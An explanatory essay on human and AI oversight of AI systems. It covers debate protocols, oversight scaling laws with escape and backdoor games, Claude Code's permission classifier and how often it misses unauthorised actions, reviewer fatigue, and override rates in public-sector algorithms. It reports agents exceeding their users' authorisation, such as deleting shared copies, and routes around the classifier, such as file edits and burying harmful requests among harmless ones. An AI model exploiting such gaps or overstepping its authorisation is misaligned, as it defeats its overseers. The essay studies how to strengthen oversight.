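Suppose the planner claims its embankment won't flood any land downstream. It divides the valley into ten sections, each section into ten stretches and each stretch into ten plots, and claims that all 1,000 plots will stay dry. The critic calculates that the water kept out of the town has to go somewhere, so at least one plot must flood. But neither model has enough computing power to work out which. If exactly one plot will flood and the rules require the critic to name it, the critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. The judge will almost certainly check a dry plot and side with the planner.

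Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to explain the problem. A computer can quickly show that a huge number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors when it is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The problem also arose unplanned in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

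The council could let the critic win whenever it proves that a flaw exists somewhere, as the calculation about the water does. But critics often only suspect a flaw, and if suspicion were enough, a dishonest critic could defeat any plan. An earlier protocol avoided this problem by making the planner write out every step of its argument in a form people could check. That can require an enormous document, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

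In prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other (the estimator) gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The models repeat this process on that claim until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer. The prover is rewarded for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, with larger rewards for larger errors, in proportion to their size.

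For the flood plan, the estimator could predict that exactly one of the ten sections contains a plot that will flood, without identifying which section. Each section then has a 90% chance of staying dry, but the plan as a whole has no chance of being right. If the prover breaks its claim down to a single plot, the estimator gives that plot a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding. When a person finds that the plot is dry, the estimator's prediction was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gets almost no reward. To get more, the prover would have to predict the flaw's location better than the estimator does.

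Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities good enough to stop a dishonest prover from winning on average. It needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts. An honest prover can also win, provided its argument is "stable". This means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole:

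chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

A small ρ (rho) means the argument is sturdy. If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. The claim that ten sections will all stay dry is false if any one floods. Its ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

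The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it can refuse a good plan in order to avoid accepting a bad one. This caution can also leave an honest prover with only a small guaranteed reward. The theorem guarantees an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels and a ρ of 10, that minimum is 1/10,000, while a single answer in the final round can be worth up to 1. Detecting such a small advantage could take a very large number of debates.

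So far this is a mathematical result, and it assumes that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 revision fixes. The revised proof shows that a critic can resist a flaw it can't locate, but not that real models would learn to do so in training.

### When the planner is much stronger than its checker

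Even a sound protocol may fail if the checker is too weak to use it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the checker and the system it checks grows. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and also rated how well it played each role.

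These are Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance of winning:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher than the Guard at the game itself, the Guard wins 1 time in 11. A 400-point gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how much general ability helps in each role. The researchers estimated the Guard's chances at that gap by fitting lines to the results.

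| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a hidden killer | 13.5% | Larger groups and several killers |
| Debate | Choose the truthful debater | 51.7% | Debaters who work together to fool the judge |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Attacks spread over many files |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Whether the AI could carry out its plan |

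Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. That high baseline is the only reason debate looks much better than the other games.

With these estimates, the Guards can work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three independent checks each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. Even when Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result, success generally fell as the overall gap grew.

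The type of task matters as well as the size of the gap. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models did better as Guards but no better as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped Houdinis more than Guards, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, though those backdoors weren't harder to spot. A town would therefore want a form of review in which extra capability helps the checker more than the planner. For example, it could require the planner to publish its flood calculations so that a checker can rerun them.

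No people judged these games, and the Houdinis cheated because they were instructed to. In the experiment with science-fiction stories, human judges with verified quotes reached 88% accuracy, so the two debate results don't contradict each other. The estimates give a reason not to assume that a method tested on a small gap will work on a large one, but they shouldn't be taken as the odds of a real planner getting past its reviewers.

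### Checkers with the same blind spots

The council could also use several checkers. If each of two checkers misses 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of faults. If they miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second adds nothing. With the correlation between their misses written as c:

share missed by both = 0.2² + c × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
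|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The number of faults that get past the same two checkers can therefore vary fivefold. A critic built on the same model as the planner is especially likely to overlook the same things. If the planner left out the village because the model tends to overlook neighbouring places, the critic may well overlook them too.

Carro and colleagues found that shared errors persisted in panels of AI judges. They deliberately gave some judges false beliefs about the topic and let the judges discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

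When the judges came from different models, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. Different models can also miss the same problem. If the planner and both critics rely on the same outdated survey of the riverbank, changing the model won't reveal that contractors have sealed the gravel.

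The town could test whether the two checkers tend to miss the same faults by planting 100 faults and counting how many both miss. A count near 4 would suggest that their misses are independent, while 12 would suggest that the second checker helps half as much as it seems to. The planted faults would have to resemble the planner's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found this difficult because the bugs people inserted were quite different from the ones models make naturally.

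They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new ones. An engineer who starts from the critic's list may check only what is on it and miss whatever the critic missed. She could avoid this by writing down her own concerns before she reads the list.

### What the person still adds

The assistant sometimes judges better alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. They may have learned some of the answers in training, as Carro and colleagues suspect of the AI judges in their own study, but a council that only wants the right answer has little reason to care about that.

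Letting the less accurate judge make the final decision on a question of fact loses the benefit of the other's accuracy. If a person who is right 70% of the time decides every disagreement with an AI, the final decision is right 70% of the time, however accurate the AI is. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss debates with two AI models, and the discussion didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

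A person who judges plans less accurately than an AI can still help keep them within acceptable bounds if either judge can stop a plan. Suppose the AI catches 78.5% of unacceptable plans, the person catches 70%, and their errors are independent. Together they catch about 94%. But if the AI wrongly objects to 21.5% of acceptable plans and the person to 30%, at least one of them objects to about 45% of acceptable plans. As with several human reviewers, an objection should therefore trigger a closer check rather than end the plan.

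People can also remove a critic's false alarms, as OpenAI's contractors did, and supply facts that no model has seen. The resident who watched contractors seal the gravel can help without being a better hydrologist than the critic, as long as she has a way to get her information into the review before the council votes.

Other questions don't have a factual answer. A critic can report that the plan demolishes 24 homes and that the alternative costs £3 million more, but the council still has to decide whether it would permit the plan. In a debate, the judge should therefore decide separately whether the claims are true and whether the plan is acceptable, so that a debater can't win a dispute about values by being right about a factual point such as the gravel.

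Somebody also has to check the assistant. Some products already leave routine approvals to a model, as Claude Code does with its automatic classifier. People can examine a random sample of the proposals it approved without seeing its reasoning. If they check 50 and find nothing wrong, the share of unacceptable proposals could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no faults found, and each check would have to be good enough to find faults that the assistant missed.

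## Why do people approve without checking, and what reduces it?

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. A developer could see dozens of these prompts in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless commands such as running a test. In August 2026 Anthropic began switching users by default to "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model) allows or blocks each command instead. Anthropic defended the change largely with an experiment on how badly people review commands.

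Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers from a research vendor worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

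Testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

Combining the testers with the classifier would barely have helped, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

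Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people catch 13.6% of those but wrongly refuse 3% of the safe ones. The 3% is an assumption, but Claude Code users reject about that share of all permission prompts in real use. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and people refuse about 14 of them. They approve the other 86 along with 9,603 safe commands, so the dangerous share falls from 1% of all commands to about 0.89% of approved ones. With the late-session catch rate of 5%, it falls only to 0.98%.

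### How far to trust the numbers

The testers weren't working on their own code and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably check more carefully. But the study's commands were obviously dangerous, and the danger in real commands is often less obvious. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent also tried to delete the copies on the shared server.

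Anthropic was also studying its own product just before changing how it worked. The article doesn't give a false refusal rate for the testers or for the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Evidence is weak elsewhere in the field too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or argues from theory.

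Anthropic's data from real use show that people approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. How often people avoid the prompts altogether is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

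The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. They evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but many of these rejections may be matters of taste. A developer might reject a safe plan because she prefers a different software library. If rejections were unrelated to danger, the approved plans would be as dangerous, on average, as all the plans proposed. No one has reported testing this by planting dangerous steps in the plans.

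Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so we can't tell from them which mode is safer overall. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072% of all sessions, against 0.063% in manual mode). Users also chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

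Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion about people, though it is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Reviewing the finished code wouldn't show that an agent had read a password file while working.

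### Independent tests of the classifier

In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

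Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets or the acceptable risk unclear. While trying to carry out these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, on the grounds that the user can review and undo those edits later. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later test of approval systems, notes that such edits still skip the classifier.

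Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The table applies all these rates to a set of commands in which 1% are dangerous.

| Check | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Dangerous share of approved commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.89% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% (assumed) | 0.98% |
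| Classifier, Anthropic's figures | 89% | 0.4% | 0.11% |
| Classifier, actions it saw in Ji and colleagues' test | 29.7% | 31.9% | 1.03% |

On ambiguous requests, then, the classifier did no better than refusing actions at random. The row with Anthropic's figures combines two different tests, so it is only a rough guide. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so they don't think their results contradict Anthropic's. No people took their test, so nobody knows whether a developer would have done better, although she would have known what she meant by her own request.

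In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the systems customers use.

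### Why checking stops

Automation bias is part of the explanation. An agent asks to run only the commands it has judged useful, so every permission prompt is also a recommendation. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Their error rate was around 55% even when information that exposed the mistake was available to them. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, since these pilots were professionals.

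People can also miss a fault when they do check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes passed every available test despite having a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often felt highly confident but missed the hidden defects, either because they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed them or because they saw the evidence but misread it.

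Danger is also rare, which makes checking feel like a waste of time, and sometimes it is. From the user's point of view, a check is worthwhile if:

chance of danger × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches half of dangerous commands, and a dangerous command would destroy eight hours of work. If one command in 100 is dangerous, each check saves 144 seconds on average, so it is well worth doing. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, each check saves only about 14 seconds, so a developer who skips it is making a sensible choice for herself. Skipping it is no longer sensible if the command could also wipe out her customers' data, but she may ignore that loss because it isn't hers. Similarly, a town official may check a flood plan for harm to the town and give little thought to the village downstream. Rarity also makes people worse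 at spotting a danger when they do look. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study looks like fatigue, but the testers may also have learned that the prompts were harmless. Suppose a tester starts with the expectations of someone who has seen ten prompts, one of them dangerous. After 50 harmless ones, she should expect about one in 60 to be dangerous. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described something similar: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Long sessions may also have attracted a different kind of tester, which would exaggerate the drop.

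The difference matters because a break would help a tired reviewer but wouldn't change what she had learned. A simple experiment could separate the two causes. After 50 prompts, some testers would rest, some would see a dangerous command and be told about it, and the others would carry on. The group whose catch rate recovered would show which cause mattered more.

Telling people about the risks, for example in another security briefing, may not be enough to make them review actions closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how carefully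 they review. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless.

People lose the skill to check a machine's work gradually, over months or years. *The oversight paradox* argues that they stay able to judge the work by doing it themselves, which they no longer do once the machine has taken it over. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The town's engineer has calculated river flows by hand for 20 years and can see at a glance that a figure is ten times too high. Her successor, who has only reviewed the planner's calculations, might miss the error.

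This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI, but nobody in these studies measured whether the same reviewers caught fewer errors after a year. If the argument is right, testing reviewers in their first month with a planner will overstate how well they will do later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the combined effect of volume, automation bias, fatigue and lost skill "oversight saturation", and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails.

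### More proposals than reviewers can read

Even a fresh, skilled and suspicious reviewer can fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

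By the end, the company's developers were writing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

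For every 100 pull requests there used to be, there were now about 310. Multiplying the shares by the volume gives a rough estimate of how many people checked. The number that got a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, but the number without one grew fourfold, from 61 to about 245, and the number that no person had reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

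It is harder to say what the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews had rarely caught anything important, or the AI reviewers caught those problems instead. Some defects may also take longer than a few months to show. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly at one company, which had an unusually generous budget for AI tools.

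Other studies report the same pressure. Respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers added to the load on reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say the extra volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. The software company StrongDM forbids human code review altogether in its instructions to its agents.

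Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found handling approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to say so. Deadlines set by managers probably make this more common.

### A model of limited attention

If reviewers have limited attention, sending them more proposals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard program scores each action that an agent proposes. It allows actions below some level of risk and escalates the rest to a person, who becomes less reliable as the day's escalations mount up:

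r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of escalations so far, and C is her capacity. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each escalation, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 90% at the 30th escalation, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

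Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part. Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The table is useful for reasoning about workload, but it isn't evidence of how many prompts a real person can handle.

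A smaller example shows how the result arises. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th are dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all of them will catch 2.8 of the five on average. Now suppose a guard forwards only 40 actions and wrongly allows one of the dangerous ones. If the other four reach her as her 5th, 15th, 25th and 35th escalations, she catches 3.8 on average. The guard's mistake costs less than her lost attention did:

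overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions escalated × reviewer's catch rate on them

With the guard, this is 80% × 95%, or 76%. Without it, the catch rate is 56%.

The order of escalations also matters. In this model, an extra escalation does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one, since it can't affect decisions already made. A council with 40 proposals to review could avoid the problem by reading the riskiest first. A developer can't do this when her agent is waiting for an answer to each request. Someone could also exploit this weakness by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

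Turan's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, when they should have been freshest. If that is the starting rate, cutting the number of prompts can at most bring a reviewer back up to it. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most of their misses had some other cause.

People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labelled 87 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 safe as the "cautious" one. These weren't real people, but an organisation that hasn't settled its acceptable bounds will have the same trouble deciding what to escalate.

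### Escalating fewer and riskier proposals

Escalating fewer commands could also help by making dangerous ones a larger share of what people review. Suppose 1% of all commands are dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. Of 10,000 commands, it would flag about 129, and 89 of those, or 69%, would be dangerous. Someone who reviewed only the flagged commands would no longer learn from experience that approving is nearly always right.

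She would still have to review the flagged commands carefully. If she refused only 17% of the dangerous commands that the classifier sent her, she would stop 15% of all dangerous commands, whereas the classifier would stop 89% by blocking them itself. It is therefore safer to block flagged commands by default and require the user to give a reason for overriding a block. Auto mode is similar. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user for permission, and manual approvals resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

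*Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that decides when to check in partly by learning from its user's past approvals. In one test, the system interpreted a user's 95% approval rate as a preference for fewer check-ins and stopped asking her to approve low-risk plans. This saves time if she approved so often because the agent's work was good, but if she was approving without reading, the system stopped asking because of her inattention. Hedwig limits the damage by always asking about certain risks, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user seems to prefer.

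Developers do want some interruptions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous. Stopping for ambiguous instructions would cover the kind of case in which Ji and colleagues found the classifier weakest, if the agent noticed the ambiguity.

### Making people think first

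Designers can also make the reviewer form a judgement before she sees the AI's, or slow her down while she decides. Dissanayake and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think about a problem before or while the AI helps them. For example, a permission prompt could require the user to name the files a command will delete before she can click "approve". If she couldn't name them, she would know she hadn't understood the command. An engineer applies the same idea when she writes down her own concerns before reading a critic's list.

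Answering a question for each prompt takes time, so this works only if there are few escalations. At 20 seconds per question, 100 prompts would take over half an hour, and people would soon learn to type anything. Ten prompts would take about three minutes.

Better displays have had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of ways to show people what an agent has done. The last tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so judging the interface by speed or confidence alone would have overstated its benefit.

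Inspecting diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, looks more promising. Developers who do this were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and reading secret files, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely, although careful code review in general was not linked to fewer approvals without close review.

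People respond to visible failures and overlook silent ones, so it may work better to make the silent ones visible. Software could first run a command on a copy of the project and list every file that disappears. Engineers did something similar with the Mars rover's AI-planned route by running its commands through a simulation. For the flood plan, a map could colour every flooded house red on both sides of the town boundary. The reviewer would then see that the village floods, even if she hadn't thought to check it. But this works only for effects that the simulation includes.

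### Planting test cases

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. This measures the catch rate and also gives reviewers a reason to check. If 10 of a reviewer's 1,000 proposals are dangerous, adding 20 planted ones roughly triples the share she should refuse, and she can be told immediately when she misses a planted one.

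A handful of planted errors is too few to estimate one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 3 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. An organisation would have to pool results across reviewers or collect them over months. The planted errors must also be harmless if approved, and they must look like the agent's real mistakes or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. Anthropic's experiment included only one planted command per tester, so it doesn't show whether regular tests make people more careful.

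The same paper suggests having reviewers regularly do the work without AI, to keep up their skills, and moving them between tasks to limit fatigue. It also recommends that nobody review output they would benefit from approving. These proposals are sensible but still need testing. To test unaided practice, a town could have some of its engineers design every tenth small drainage scheme without AI, then compare the share of planted errors they catch with the share caught by engineers who only review.

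### Reviewing whole plans

Approving one plan takes less attention than approving every step. A developer who spends five seconds on each of 100 prompts could instead spend those eight minutes reading a single plan. She would also see how the steps fit together, which can be hard to tell from 100 separate prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans in a way they don't with prompts.

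A plan can leave out the detail that matters. "Delete old branches" sounds reasonable, but the developer can't tell from it that the agent will also delete the copies on the shared server. Agents may also depart from an approved plan, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. To prevent both problems, the plan would have to list what the agent may change, and software would have to block everything else. Developers seem to want such limits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

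Some approvals become unnecessary if the agent can't do much harm. Because of the risk of attacks, Willison looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause damage. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible. A developer who can restore earlier versions of files doesn't need to approve every edit. The town can let its planner redraw maps and rerun flood calculations without approval, and save its reviewers' time for the demolition order.

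## When do organisations consult people without letting them change anything?

Suppose the town keeps its engineer free to review the demolition order. She reads it closely, suspects that the embankment would flood the village downstream, and signs anyway. Perhaps the contractor starts on Monday and a proper check would take two weeks, or the flood calculations are in a file she can't open. Her job may allow her to comment but not to refuse. Or she may fear being punished like the last colleague who held up a project. More careful reading wouldn't help in any of these cases, because she lacks time, information, authority or protection, which only her employer can provide.

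### What a reviewer needs to see

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can oversee an AI agent only if they know what it can do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before mistakes build up. Developers of the systems they observed concentrated on ways to step in, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But being able to pause an agent is little use to people who can't tell when they should.

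Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology lab that tests agents on everyday research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the results were close enough to pass the lab's test. The researchers found the error when they went through the agent's steps. Even an attentive reviewer who saw only the results would have approved them.

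A complete record of an AI system's steps doesn't by itself let people review its work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. An employer that hands over such a log and allows five minutes for review has disclosed every step but hasn't given people enough time to read them.

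The lab's scientists had expertise and were free to reject bad work, because the project's purpose was to find it. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence about the role of information but not about the role of authority. Passi and Singh also recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it in the lab.

### Permission to refuse, at a price

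Poland's job centres provide better evidence about authority. From 2014 to 2019, their clerks used software that scored an unemployed person's answers to 24 questions and recommended one of three profiles. The clerk could accept or change the recommended profile, which determined what help the person could get. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks changed just under 1% of recommendations. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites research that put the rate below 4%.

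AlgorithmWatch reports that the main problem was clerks' lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but that they also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The procedure made this worse, because clerks had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the software. If a clerk disagreed with five recommendations a day and each justification took ten minutes, she would spend 50 minutes a day on justifications, while agreeing would take a few clicks.

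The rate was low even though staff had doubts about the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. The paper attributes this reluctance partly to policy and to how offices were run, so automation bias can't be the whole explanation.

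Clerks also had no say over the most important decision, which was how many people went into each profile. The labour ministry tuned the scoring to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. People in the third profile could get hardly any help. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated in its documents that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. One adjustment by the ministry could therefore move a larger share of people than all the clerks' corrections.

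### Reading an override rate

Reviewers elsewhere rarely disagree with software either. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise its rating, but the Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the rating in 95% of cases.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off more than 300,000 denials of payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than VioGén's 95%, even though it doesn't show how often doctors overrode the software.

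A low override rate can have very different causes. Imagine three job centres that each handle 1,000 cases and override the software 40 times:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the software would get wrong | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Errors avoided by changing the answers typed in | 0 | 0 | 160 |
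| Wrong profiles after review | 0 | 224 | 0 |

Office A has good software and careful clerks. Office B's clerks override 4% of recommendations at random. Office C's clerks often disagree with the software, but instead of formally overriding it, they enter answers that produce the profile they want.

Some Polish clerks behaved like those in Office C. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that caseworkers sometimes influenced the result through the data they entered, and HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. Other clerks treated the computer's answer as final. The workaround may help the unemployed person, but it also makes the software look more accurate than it is, which gives the ministry less reason to fix it.

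A high override rate isn't proof of good review either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number held in jail before trial. Judges also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. An agency could satisfy that guidance by getting staff to disagree more often, even if they did so at random like the clerks in Office B.

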